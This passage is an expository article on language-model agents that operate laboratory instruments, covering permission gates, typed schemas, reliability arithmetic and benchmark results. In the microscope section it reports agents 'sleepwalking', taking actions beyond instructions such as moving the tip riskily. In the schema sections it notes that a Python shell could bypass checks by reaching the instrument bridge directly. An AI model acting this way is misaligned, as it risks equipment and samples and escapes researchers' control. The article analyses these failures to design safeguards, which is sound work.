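# Constrained actions and reliability for language-model agents in laboratories

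## How a language model comes to operate a laboratory instrument

A laboratory agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide what scientific equipment should do next. The model only produces text. Other software reads the text, turns parts of it into commands for pumps, robot arms or detectors, and returns the results to the model as text. Since 2023 chemists have used such agents to program pipetting robots and launch syntheses on a remote platform, and more recently to choose which samples a mass spectrometer measures. A wrong command can break a machine or use up an irreplaceable sample, so developers limit which actions the model's text can trigger. Which wrong commands a limit can stop depends a good deal on where it is applied between the text and the equipment.

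### The loop and the laboratory

A program sends the model a goal and a list of functions, with a description of each and the input it expects. The model replies with a request to run one of them, the program runs it, and the result goes into the model's next input. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent whose model has to write under fixed keywords. The model reasons about the state of the task after "Thought", names a function after "Action" and supplies the function's input after "Action Input". Text generation then pauses while the program tries to run the function. The program returns the result under "Observation", and the model starts another thought. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

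A structured request of this kind, which names a software function and its parameters, is called a tool call, and a language model running in such a loop is called an agent. In an interview by Smith (2025), *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*, Gabe Gomes and Robert MacKnight, two of the chemists behind another early system, Coscientist, describe the change as one from "passive" to "active" environments. In a passive environment the model answers from what it learned in training, whereas in an active one it can query a database, run specialised software or control equipment.

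AI systems controlled laboratory equipment before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the first direct control to Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. Two "robot scientists" followed. Adam ran yeast experiments to decide between competing hypotheses about genes, and Eve screened compounds for drug discovery, using each round of results to choose what to test next. King treats Eve as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, meaning automated equipment coupled to software that chooses the next experiment from earlier results. The term excludes robots that work through a fixed list of experiments, even if they run unattended.

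Chemists usually describe the work of such a laboratory as a cycle with four steps: design an experiment, make the samples, test them, and analyse the measurements. Machines now do much of the making and testing. Getting from the analysis to the next design is harder to automate, because it often means weighing an unexpected result against the purpose of the study, and fixed rules are poorly suited to that. A language model looks useful for this step.

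### One request, from sentence to data

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operated a liquid chromatograph coupled to a mass spectrometer at the University of Toronto. The instrument separates a mixture into its components and identifies them by the mass of their ions. The agent used it to find which oxidant produced the most azo dye from the starting material, p-toluidine. People had prepared the plate by hand, filling 28 wells with six oxidant systems at four strengths each and four controls. The agent ran the measurements as a campaign, which is a series of measurements towards one objective under one set of limits. A researcher approved those limits once, at the start.

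Suppose the researcher now types "measure the sample in well B2." (B2 held p-toluidine, sodium hypochlorite and TEMPOL.) The model can look up the state of the campaign, including earlier results and the number of injections left. It replies with a tool call to the function for submitting a well, with B2 as the argument. Before anything reaches the instrument, the program that runs the agent checks the arguments and the emergency stop, then checks that the campaign is active, that B2 is on the approved list and not already in the queue, and that the budget allows another injection. A server confirms that B2 contains a registered sample and opens a measurement record. Then a small service on the computer beside the instrument claims the machine so that no other session can start a run, checks the measurement method against its own list of approved methods, and queues the job.

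The request becomes a command to the instrument only at this stage, through a driver, which is software that translates general commands into those of a particular device. In Toronto, an open-source Python framework called MoSeS does this together with the manufacturer's chromatography software. They must convert "B2" into a position in the tray from which the sampling needle can draw. The instrument then injects 0.2 microlitres, runs a seven-minute separation, and records ultraviolet absorption and mass spectra.

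Writing drivers is a large share of the work of building these laboratories. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common language between agents and instruments, cites the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose software runs 28 devices of 16 types, with a hand-written adapter for each type. A plan can end in an instrument program, but *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for robotic laboratories, also lists coordinated robot workflows and robots that handle objects by sight.

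When the run finishes, the raw file goes into a database. A background process detects the file, copies it into the agent's workspace and starts a new turn of the model with a short message that names the well and the file. Ordinary analysis software extracts the peaks, and the model interprets them and picks the next well.

Well B2 showed no peak for acetanilide, a reference compound added in equal amounts to every well on the plate, so each should have shown one. The agent flagged that the manual transfer of the sample had probably failed. At least two of the campaign's twenty injections went to B2 and produced no usable data. When the researcher later asked the agent to run B2 again, the service beside the instrument refused the agent's tool call because somebody was running the machine directly from the manufacturer's software.

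### What an agent can request, and what it may request now

An agent's action set is all the actions it can request. In the Toronto system, these include reading records, searching the literature, running Python in a sandbox, analysing files, registering a plate, submitting a well within a campaign and submitting a single injection outside a campaign (a direct injection). Only some of these actions are permitted at a given moment, depending on the state of the laboratory. The agent can always request a direct injection, but the software carries it out only while a researcher has a switch labelled "Agent execution" turned on. Early in the study, the agent made such a request with the switch off. The software rejected it, and the agent posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher.

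The hardware can usually do much more than the agent can make it do. A chromatograph will run methods that nobody has approved for this campaign and draw from samples that nobody has registered. Those options are open to a person using the manufacturer's software but not to the agent, although both use the same needle and pumps.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against assuming that an agent may use a function because the function exists. They separate the model's proposal from the surrounding software's later decision on whether policy allows the action, and from the final authorisation by the service that performs it. In the B2 example, the model could propose actions. Execution authority, the power to determine what runs, lay with the software and with the researcher who approved the campaign and controlled the switch.

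A developer who wants an agent never to do something can either write an instruction into the model's input, such as "do not start a synthesis without asking", or remove the function that does it. An instruction makes the unwanted request less likely, but if the model produces the tool call anyway, the program will run it. If the function has been removed, the program returns an error regardless of why the model produced the request. This matters because models do stray from instructions. Zhu and Cai cite a 2025 evaluation of an agent that operated an atomic-force microscope, in which the agent departed from instructions often enough that the evaluators named the behavior "sleepwalking".

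ChemCrow has two ways to get the user's permission before an experiment, and only one is built into the tool that launches it. A tool called Human lets the model put questions to the user, who can instruct the agent to seek permission through it before launching an experiment, but whether the agent does so depends on the model. Another tool, ReactionExecute, starts a synthesis on a robot and prompts the user for permission as its last step before the launch. The model therefore can't start a synthesis without triggering the prompt, as long as it has no other route to the robot.

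The weak point of removing a function is that it helps only if none of the remaining functions can produce the same effect.

### Four commands, eighteen tools

Coscientist shows how badly a short list of functions can mislead. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, built it at Carnegie Mellon University around a "Planner", a language model with four commands. GOOGLE took a search query, and DOCUMENTATION took a query about the manuals of the laboratory hardware. PYTHON took code, which ran in an isolated container for calculations. EXPERIMENT also took code, and this code went to the equipment: a pipetting robot or a commercial cloud laboratory. (The same command could also produce written instructions for a person to follow.)

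In the main demonstration, the Planner had to carry out two standard carbon–carbon coupling reactions, Suzuki and Sonogashira, with reagents on a plate and a combined heater and shaker. The heater-shaker had come out after the model's training data ended, and the first program used the wrong name for it. The model then consulted the documentation and corrected the program, the robot ran it, and chemical analysis found both target products. Nobody had to add a fifth command for heating, because EXPERIMENT already gave access to everything in the robot's programming interface.

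In the Toronto campaign, the function for submitting a well accepts one of 28 wells, with the method and injection volume already fixed, so there are 28 possible requests. For a pipetting robot with two 96-well plates, a single transfer from one plate to the other has 96 × 96 = 9,216 possible pairs of wells. A program of just three such transfers can therefore be written in about 780 billion ways, before any choice of volume, temperature or waiting time. Four commands, one of which runs code on the robot, thus allow more actions than anyone could list.

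Because heating is a line inside a program rather than a separate command, a developer can't forbid it by deleting a command. The developer must instead restrict what the code can express, for instance with a schema (a machine-checkable description of valid requests), or inspect each program before it runs.

ChemCrow, from the same year, gave its model more tools, 18 in all, but its intended way of controlling hardware was more restricted. Most of the tools look up or calculate something, such as a molecule's price, its weight or whether a patent covers it. A few check for hazardous substances. ReactionExecute, the tool built for physical work, receives a molecule to make, whereas EXPERIMENT receives a program. ReactionExecute obtains a synthesis plan from IBM's prediction software, revises the steps when IBM's robotic platform reports a problem such as too little solvent, and launches the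 run. ChemCrow used it to make the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts.

However, one of the 18 tools is a working Python shell. Whether code in that shell could have reached the robot without ReactionExecute depends on the network access and passwords available to it, which a list of tool names doesn't include. To know an agent's action set, one also has to know what its code can connect to.

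### Three kinds of loss

When an ordinary tool call such as a web search fails, it wastes a few seconds. Zhu and colleagues argue that instruments need separate treatment because their operations can injure people or destroy equipment, they consume reagents and irreplaceable samples, and their results mean little without units, a calibration and an estimate of uncertainty. Nobody had implemented their proposed protocol when they published it, but these reasons don't depend on it, and they correspond to three kinds of loss worth distinguishing.

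Injury and damaged equipment are the most obvious risks. Gomes and MacKnight give the example of a model that suggests mixing incompatible chemicals. Such a mixture can be dangerous even when the machine makes every movement correctly, so a limit on speed or position would not prevent the harm.

Using up samples is a less noticeable kind of loss. An injection of 0.2 microlitres leaves most of a well's contents, which is why B2 could be tested again, but a synthesis uses up its starting materials whatever it produces. Instrument time can't be recovered either. The Toronto limit on the number of injections caps these losses but would not prevent an accident.

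A command can pass every check and still produce invalid data. The campaign's injections of B2 used a permitted well, an approved method and a working instrument, but the resulting files contained no usable measurement. If the agent had recorded the missing dye peak as "no product", the results would have listed an unmeasured reaction as a failure. For later simulated runs on the same plate, Liu and colleagues added a prompt rule telling the agent to retry a well once if the reference peak is too small, then report it as unmeasurable and leave it out. In a self-driving laboratory, such a mistake can also misdirect later experiments, because the software chooses them using the results it already has.

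## Why laboratories need predictable agents, and how predictable they are

The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, runs at night with nobody there. Its robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, the work stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert. The student can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. The laboratory works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but it loses much of that advantage if somebody has to fix a problem every night.

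When an agent runs a laboratory machine overnight, a wrong command that doesn't stop the line, as a jammed rack would, can go on consuming samples until morning. People who leave an agent in charge therefore want to know in advance what it will do. But "predictable" can mean several things, and a system can be predictable in some senses and not in others.

### Repeatable and wrong

A procedure is deterministic if the same input and starting state always produce the same commands or analysis. It is repeatable if running it again gives nearly the same measurements. A system's reliability is how often it completes a defined task correctly in repeated runs under stated conditions. A conclusion is scientifically correct if the reported material, yield or mechanism is real.

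*The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (Kitchin, 2025) describes Claude-Light, a small teaching instrument with a three-colour lamp and a light sensor that anyone can operate over the internet. The resemblance to the name of Anthropic's models is a coincidence. Kitchin wrote an ordinary script, with no language model in it, that measured 20 random lamp settings and fitted a statistical model to 16 of them. The fit predicted the other four very well. He then used it to find the setting that should give a reading of 10,000 on each of three colour channels, and ran that setting ten times.

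The red readings averaged about 10,430, with a standard deviation of 67. All thirty readings, across the three channels, were above the target of 10,000. The script fixes its random numbers, so it would propose the same setting again from the same data, and the measurements agree with one another to within a percent or so. But if the red channel must be within 1% of the target, the procedure fails all ten times. The fitted model's estimated uncertainty for that channel was 84, about a fifth of the actual miss. Kitchin gives no cause. Daylight and office lights reach the sensor, so one possible cause is a change in the room between fitting and testing. Comparing the average with the target exposed the error, which another run at the same setting would not have done.

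The A-Lab's 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the laboratory had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Sisson recounts that the paper later received a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The robots' success in mixing and heating powders couldn't settle either question. As a general rule, Zhu and Cai say, instrument success and scientific validity need different evaluators. A log of completed runs is good evidence that the instruments worked but very little evidence that the scientific claims are valid.

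Even determinism is hard to get from language models. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word each time, but agents with this setting still don't always behave the same way twice, as the microscope results below show. An agent that writes new analysis code for each request may also analyse the same data in different ways. Kitchin notes that vendors retire models, perhaps after just a few years, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce older work.

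### The arithmetic of long procedures

If a procedure has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole procedure succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With 30 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. For the whole procedure to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed with probability 0.95^(1/30), or about 0.998, which allows fewer than two failures per thousand steps.

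| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a check catches and repairs 90% of faults, a step that goes wrong once in 100 times leaves a lasting fault only once in 1,000. This raises the 30-step procedure's chance of finishing without a lasting fault from 74% to 97% (the second and last rows of the table). Making the agent ten times more accurate would have the same effect, but a check is often easier to build.

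That calculation depends on faults being repaired, not just detected. A camera can detect a spilled sample, but the sample is still lost. An irreversible step therefore has to be checked before the command runs.

Measurements from a robot show the same pattern. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent*, tested a two-armed system that assembles laboratory protocols from skills it has already learned. They ran 25 single skills 50 times each with error recovery switched off, and success rates ranged from 84% to 100%. They then ran two complete tasks 50 times each with recovery switched on. The task with 20 skill calls succeeded in 66% of runs, and the one with 31 succeeded in 58%. Under the simple formula, those rates correspond to about 98% success per call, even with recovery. To finish the longer task 95% of the time, the robot would need to reduce its unrepaired failures per call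 to roughly a tenth of the current rate.

### When steps share a cause

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, but laboratory steps often don't, because many failures have a common cause. In the Toronto campaign, for example, the agent suspected that the manual transfer into well B2 had failed. If it had, a second injection from the same well would have failed for the same reason.

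If a detector is badly calibrated in 1% of runs and perfect otherwise, and bad calibration ruins every measurement in a run, each of 30 measurements still succeeds 99% of the time. The complete procedure now also succeeds 99% of the time, instead of 74%, because all the failures fall in the same few runs. But measuring again with the same detector won't reveal the error, because the second measurement will agree with the first. The 90% in the earlier calculation was for a check that doesn't share the fault it is meant to detect.

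Steps can also depend on each other because the result of one changes what the next should be. *Labference* gives the example of a centrifuge with twelve slots, in which two tubes of equal mass must sit opposite each other. The plan is to put the tubes in slots 1 and 7, but if the first tube ends up in slot 2, the second must go in slot 8. A robot that still follows the original plan will insert the second tube perfectly into slot 7 but leave the rotor unbalanced.

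In that case, the software has recorded the tube in slot 1, but the tube is in slot 2. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that laboratories log whether each step was physically completed and what conditions were actually reached, so that the software's record cannot differ from the state of the apparatus without anyone noticing. A sensor reading is stronger evidence that the tube is in place than a driver's report that it sent a command.

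Repeated trials of an agent can also lose their independence. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes this problem in its tests of agents in simulated worlds. An agent can sensibly use logs from old runs as evidence, but these logs can contain previous answers, so ten successes may be one discovery copied nine times. The agency therefore isolates the runs from each other and restricts the agents' memory.

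### What a clean record can show

Seventeen of the 25 skills in the *BioAgent* tests succeeded in all 50 trials, but entering them in the formula as 100% could overstate their reliability, because a skill that occasionally fails can still succeed 50 times in a row. If a skill's true failure rate is *q*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, or about 6% for 50 runs without a failure.

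So a skill with a perfect record might still fail once in every 17 attempts. If 20 such skills all failed as often as the bound allows, a procedure that used each of them once would succeed only about 29% of the time. It is very unlikely that every skill is that bad, so 29% is not a forecast, but the perfect records alone don't rule it out.

By the same bound, a laboratory would have to see about 1,750 runs of a step without a failure to support the 99.8% success rate per step that a 30-step procedure needs. With the seven-minute separation from the Toronto campaign, this would take eight and a half days of uninterrupted instrument time and 1,750 injections for one kind of step. *ChemWorld* (2026), which offers simulated chemistry experiments as an alternative, lists samples, instrument access and turnaround as the limits on large-scale, strictly matched repetition in physical laboratories.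 These limits help explain why *AutoLabs* (2025), which describes an agent for a liquid-handling robot, still called the reliability of such agents under-examined.

### One hundred tasks on a real microscope

*Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure reliability on hardware. An atomic force microscope moves a fine tip across a surface to map its height and friction. In the team's system, AILA, a planner model passes each request to one of two other agents. One consults the microscope's documentation and writes Python code to drive the instrument, while the other processes the images. The team wrote a set of 100 tasks for AILA, called AFMBench, and ran each task three times with the sampling temperature set to zero.

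GPT-4o, the best of four models, succeeded on 65% of tasks, and GPT-3.5, the weakest, on 32.8%. GPT-4o succeeded on 88.3% of tasks that involved only documentation, 33.3% of image analysis tasks and 56.7% of calculation tasks. It succeeded on 23.3% of tasks that combined documentation with analysis and 36.7% of those that combined it with calculation, compared with the 29% and 50% or so that multiplying the separate rates would give. The comparison is rough because the combined tasks are different tasks, but combining the parts seems to have added difficulty beyond that of each part.

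Mandal and colleagues counted a task as successful only if all three trials succeeded, but they counted errors trial by trial. GPT-4o failed in 29% of its 300 trials and succeeded in 71%. If each trial had succeeded independently at that rate, all three would have succeeded for about 36% of tasks (0.71³), far below the reported 65%. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks. If the reported figures are exact, the 35 tasks that did not pass had 18 successful trials among them. So between 9 and 18 tasks succeeded in some trials and failed in others, despite the zero temperature, and at least 17 failed in all three.

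(These counts need some caution. GPT-3.5's 32.8% isn't a whole number of tasks out of 100, so the team may not have applied the all-three rule everywhere.)

The two groups call for different responses. Retrying may rescue a task that works some of the time, but if the agent always gets the task wrong, each retry only uses up instrument time and perhaps a sample. Tasks that sometimes work are more misleading in a demonstration, because a single successful run doesn't show whether the agent is dependable.

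Most of GPT-4o's errors were in the code it wrote, and these occurred in 21.7% of all trials. AILA lets the model see the error message and try again up to 20 times, so these errors remained after repeated attempts at repair. On a real instrument, a failed run may do harm even if the model then fixes the code, since a program can move the tip before it reaches the faulty line.

Another 17 of the 300 trials (5.7%) involved "sleepwalking", or departures from instructions. (The first version of the paper, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, posted in January 2025, gave 15%, but that figure is inconsistent with the 29% total in the same version.) In one case, the model was told only to change the cantilever but also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. In another, it was told to capture an image and calculate friction but performed additional actions.

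The final answer in such a trial can be correct, which is a reason to record the agent's actions as well as its answer. At 5.7% per task, an agent that worked through 30 tasks would have about an 83% chance of taking at least one unrequested action, if these events were independent. They may not be, because GPT-4o's failures clustered on certain tasks. The rate could therefore be higher in a laboratory whose tasks resemble those, and almost zero in others.

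Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models in earlier question-and-answer tests on materials science, but on the microscope it made errors in 51.6% of trials, far more than GPT-4o. It scored 85.3% on documentation alone, close to GPT-4o's score, but it often sent work to the wrong one of the two agents, which caused errors in 28.3% of trials. Two further tests addressed whether the result reflects AILA's division into two agents more than the model. The team tried Claude with a different standard for connecting models to tools and got consistent results. They also reran ten tasks with a single agent that had all the tools. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 70% to 58%, and the other models' rates hardly changed.

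Ten tasks are a small sample, but they are some evidence against the objection. Knowing about microscopy and operating a microscope are at least partly separate skills, so a good exam score is weak evidence that a model can operate one. The same doubt applies to question-based tests of whether a model recognises hazards.

Rephrasing a request also took GPT-4o from completing part of a task to completing all of it, and more detailed prompts generally worked better. A success rate therefore describes a model together with its prompts and tools. All four models date from 2024, so 65% is not a sound estimate for a current agent. The scores are more useful for showing how failures were distributed.

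### Choosing the right weight and moving it

The newer *Labference* report (November 2026) measures separately whether a robot chooses the right operation and whether it carries it out, because a single success rate can't distinguish a wrong plan from a poor grip. Its first results come from a weighing task in a physics simulator with one robot arm. An unlabelled sample lies on a balance beside weights of 10, 20, 50 and 100 grams. The robot must read the display and add the one weight that brings the total to a target. If the display shows 130 grams and the target is 180, it needs the 50-gram weight.

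Scoring depends on the physical result rather than the command sent. The robot must release the correct weight, and the balance reading must then stay within one gram of the target for three seconds. A reading that is briefly right because the gripper is pressing on the pan doesn't count.

Two of the tested systems, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, are robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. After training on 180 demonstrations of the task, each attempted it 50 times. They chose the correct weight in 20% and 18% of attempts, respectively, and completed the task in 16% and 8%. Random choice would be correct 25% of the time, since exactly one of the four weights is right. With a reading of 170 grams and a target of 180, one policy moved the 100-gram weight and the other the 50-gram weight, though both grasped the weight and placed it on the balance competently.

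A third system, in which a GPT model controls the arm, chose the correct weight in all ten of its trials and completed eight. The investigators associate the two failures with weights that slipped or fell from the gripper. Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely. By the reasoning above, ten correct choices are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%, and eight completions with a true completion rate from about 44% to 97%. The GPT system also ran under different conditions from the other two, so the scores don't form a fair ranking. Still, a difference as large as 100% against 20% in choosing the weight is hard to explain by chance.

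π0.5 matched the GPT system at movement, completing the task eight of the ten times it chose the right weight. In this small sample, the language model's advantage lay entirely in reading the balance and working out what was missing. Software that limits which weight the robot may pick up could have helped the first two systems a good deal, but it would not have stopped the GPT system's grip from slipping.

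The GPT system needed about 30 minutes of computation per trial for some 50 seconds of movement. The simulator pauses while the model computes, so the delay did not lower the scores. In a real laboratory, a sample on a balance can usually wait half an hour, but a heated reaction mixture keeps changing, so the reading the robot acts on may be out of date by the time it moves.

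## Limiting the commands an agent can express

A developer can restrict what a tool call may contain, so that any other request fails before it reaches a machine. Each restriction moves a decision from the model to the developer, who can also get it wrong.

### Four levels of command

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to warm vial 3 to 60 °C for half an hour. The developer can let the model express this in at least four ways.

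| Level | What the model writes | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Free code | A Python program for the robot | Anything the robot's programming interface allows |
| Device calls | Heater 2 to 60 °C; wait 30 minutes; heater 2 off | Which device, which settings, in what order, when to stop |
| Typed operation | heat_to(3, 60, 30) | Which vial, how hot, how long, what to do next |
| Approved method | run_method("warming", 3) | Which sample, and whether to run the method |

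Coscientist's EXPERIMENT command and the microscope agent AILA both let the model write free-form code. A model that only fills in three fields can't make the coding mistakes that caused most of GPT-4o's errors on the microscope. The Toronto campaign is near the restrictive end, because the model chose only which well to measure.

Device calls leave the order of events to the model, although their simplicity makes them look safer than code. If one call switches on a heater, it stays on until another call switches it off. If the model omits the second call, or its program crashes before making it, the vial keeps heating. A typed operation can include the wait and the shutoff in its own code, so the model cannot omit them.

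Even a well-designed heat_to function does not limit an agent's commands to the heater if the agent can also reach the heater through a Python shell, because it can still write arbitrary code there.

### What a schema accepts

An operation is "typed" when a schema declares the type, units and limits of each input. For example, the schema for heat_to(vessel, temperature, duration) might allow six vessels, whole-number temperatures from 20 to 80 °C and whole-number durations from 1 to 240 minutes. That range includes 61 temperatures, so the schema allows 6 × 61 × 240 = 87,840 different calls.

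The schema always rejects a request for 90 °C, vessel 7 or a duration of "half an hour", however the model phrased its reasoning. But it accepts a request to heat vessel 3 when that vessel is empty, because it checks only the vessel number, temperature and duration, not the vessel's contents. Catching that error requires a second check against the current state of the laboratory. The schema also can't detect when the model means vessel 3 but writes 4, since the other five vessels are all valid choices.

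This protection can catch some unit errors and miss others. If a step calls for 25 °C and the model gives the temperature in kelvin, the schema rejects the value of 298. If the model gives it in degrees Fahrenheit, the schema accepts 77 as a Celsius value, and the sample ends up 52 °C too hot.

The limits also apply only to individual calls. If there are *N* possible calls, there are *N*ᵏ possible sequences of *k* calls, so two calls to heat_to allow about 7.7 billion sequences. Some sequences defeat the purpose of the limits. For example, the schema caps heating at four hours per call, but six four-hour calls in a row heat the same vessel for 24 hours.

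An agent can be safe even if it can produce a huge number of command sequences. The Toronto agent could have arranged its twenty injections from 28 wells in roughly 10²⁹ ways, and the worst of them would have wasted some sample and a few hours of instrument time. A developer can't inspect that many sequences but can often work out the worst outcome the permitted calls could produce together, which is easier when each call does little.

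### A microscope behind thirty tools

Language models often produce well-formed requests with impossible values, such as a negative exposure time or a stage tilt of 95°. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) addresses this problem, among others, for electron microscopes. The paper's software, NUANCE-MCP, gives a model 30 typed tools for jobs such as moving the stage, focusing, inserting a detector and recording a spectrum.

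The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A server publishes a list of tools, each with a description and an input schema, and any compatible agent can read the list and send requests, so developers don't have to write a new connection for every model. The standard doesn't set how far a microscope stage may tilt, so whoever writes the server has to set that limit.

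The NUANCE-MCP server checks each request with Pydantic, a Python library that compares data with declared types and ranges. Tilt must be between −80° and 80°, and exposure between 0.001 and 60 seconds. If a value is out of range, the server rejects the request and returns an error that names the field and the limit. Otherwise an adapter, which acts as a driver, translates the request for the instrument. Many manufacturers' functions load only inside the manufacturer's own program, so the adapter may have to pass the command to a small plug-in there, which dos Reis and Dravid call a bridge.

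In the first version of the software, each tool did its own checking, and an out-of-range value often produced an obscure error from the manufacturer's program. Moving all the checks to one place gave the model an error it could act on. When somebody told the agent to tilt the stage to 95°, the model sent 95, the server rejected it, and the agent reported the limit and suggested an angle within range. This shows that the check works, but not how often a model would choose a bad angle unprompted, because the person supplied the bad value.

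The software has 120 automated tests that run without a language model, and all of them pass every time. They show that the checks work in the cases the developers thought of. In another 15 automated tests, a model has to carry out short microscopy tasks. With qwen2.5, a small model that runs on a local computer, 12 to 15 of these passed in each run. The failures came from the same three tests, where the model sometimes put the steps in a different order.

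A schema that checks one call at a time can't detect calls made in the wrong order, because each call may be valid on its own. NUANCE-MCP also includes six "skills", which are written procedures for common jobs such as aligning the beam. A skill gives the model an ordered list of calls, but the model still issues them one by one and can change the order.

Five small models, including qwen2.5, later passed all 15 tests in a single run each. By the bound in the previous section, 15 passes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%, and dos Reis and Dravid warn against reading much into the result.

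The schema provides what the paper calls "bounded execution", which the paper distinguishes from safety. Interlocks (controls in the device that block an operation whatever the agent requests), operator approval and models of specimen damage have to come from elsewhere. For instance, the schema allows a 60-second exposure, but it also allows thirty in a row, which could ruin a specimen that the electron beam damages.

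The bridge is another weak point, because it accepts commands from any program on the same computer. The schema check happens earlier, in the server. An agent that also had a general Python shell on that computer might be able to send commands straight to the bridge and bypass the schema.

All of this work used a simulator. The two researchers are reporting their tests on real instruments separately, so readers can't judge from this paper how well the method works on hardware. The researchers also have a pending patent application on related technology.

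### Languages for whole procedures

A chemical programming language can describe a complete procedure, including the order of its steps, and software can check the description before any equipment moves. A prominent example is XDL, the Chemical Description Language, which expresses a synthesis as a series of standard operations. XDL is part of the Chemputer, an automated synthesis platform.

*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes how a program called the Chempiler compiles an XDL script into instructions for a specific hardware platform. To do this, the Chempiler uses a graph of the platform's equipment and how the pieces connect. The same script can therefore run on different platforms, and a script that calls for a filtration should fail to compile if the graph contains no filter.

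XDL also has a simulation mode that runs a procedure in software. The more the language can express, the less one simulation can establish. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) describes adding conditional execution to XDL to make it a full programming language. Conditional execution lets a script do different things depending on whether a condition holds. One simulation covers a fixed list of thirty steps because the list has only one path, but a script with ten independent yes-or-no branches can have 1,024 paths. For a language that can express any computation, no checker can determine for every possible script whether it will ever finish. A laboratory can avoid much of this problem by accepting only scripts without loops or by setting a time limit, but it then loses some of the new flexibility.

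The language model translates ordinary prose into the formal language. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes an earlier translator, trained specifically to turn English procedures into actions such as "SetTemperature" and "Extract". Its output matched the reference translation exactly for 61% of the test samples. Exact matching is a strict measure, since a sentence can have more than one acceptable translation, but the result suggests that many errors can enter the script before a compiler checks it.

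One remedy is to let the model correct its own script. *Large Language Models in Drug Discovery and Development* (2024) describes 2023 work by Yoshikawa and colleagues, who used GPT-3 to write XDL plans from plain-language instructions. A verifier returned errors to the model, which then tried again.

Such a loop can repair only the errors that the verifier detects. Suppose a plan refers to a flask that the platform doesn't have. If the verifier checks only that the flask exists, the model can clear the error by substituting any flask on the platform, even one that holds the wrong solution.

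Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2024), in *Validation of the Scientific Literature via Chemputation Augmented by Large Language Models*, took instructions from published procedures. ("Chemputation" is the programming of chemical robots to do experiments.) The 2026 paper from this work, *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, reports that chemists have published more than 65 million reactions and that one large database has gained almost 30 million since 2014, far more than people could check by hand. Procedures also leave out parameters and use different terms for the same thing, and a language model could help with these problems.

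A model translating a published procedure into a robot script can also add errors that no compiler will find. For example, "stir overnight" contains no number, but a robot needs one. The script will compile whether the model writes 12 hours or 16, and unless the value is marked as a guess, readers can't tell it from one that the original chemists reported. If the robot then fails to make the compound, either the published procedure or the translation could be at fault. Success is easier to interpret because it shows that at least this version of the procedure works.

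Cronin has a commercial interest in the approach. He is the founder and chief executive of Chemify, whose chemputation platform is the subject of Manufacturing Chemist's *Chemify founder publishes three papers validating Chemputation platform for automated drug discovery* (2026).

The best comparison for measuring how often a model's output has the right form but the wrong content comes from computing jobs in population genetics, which involve no instruments. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*, Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a structured form with populations, chromosomes and regions of the genome. Fixed code then built the computing job from the form, so identical forms always produced identical jobs.

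Claude Opus 4.6 got every field right on 44% of 150 questions when it relied on its own knowledge, and on 83% when given documents in which specialists had listed the valid codes and coordinates. Most of its remaining errors were on the 60 questions that Balis and colleagues had deliberately made incomplete or invalid. When questions used explicit codes or common names, all three tested models scored 100% when given the list of codes. Listing the valid terms therefore removed most ordinary translation errors, but vague requests remained risky however strict the form was.

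### Putting the analysis into the tool

An agent that analyses data doesn't move equipment, but its results often determine the next experiment. In *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) argue that the model should choose an analysis program and its inputs, then leave the calculation to the program. They built such programs for two instruments at a research centre in Crete.

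The first handles photoluminescence, the light a material gives off after a laser excites it. A researcher measures the spectrum at 21 laser powers, finds the height and position of the emission peak in each, and fits the heights to the formula *I* = *aP*ᵇ, where *I* is the peak intensity, *P* is the laser power and *a* is a constant. If the exponent *b* is 1, doubling the power doubles the peak intensity.

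To test repeatability, Adamidis and colleagues gave their system and three commercial chatbots the same data file and plain-language request four times each. The chatbots wrote their own analysis code.

| | Fixed tool | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid results | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Exponent *b* | 1.025 | 0.899–1.000 | 1.001–1.025 | about 0.24 |
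| Spread in peak intensity | under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | – |
| Average time (min:s) | 0:34 | 4:21 | 5:15 | 1:50 |

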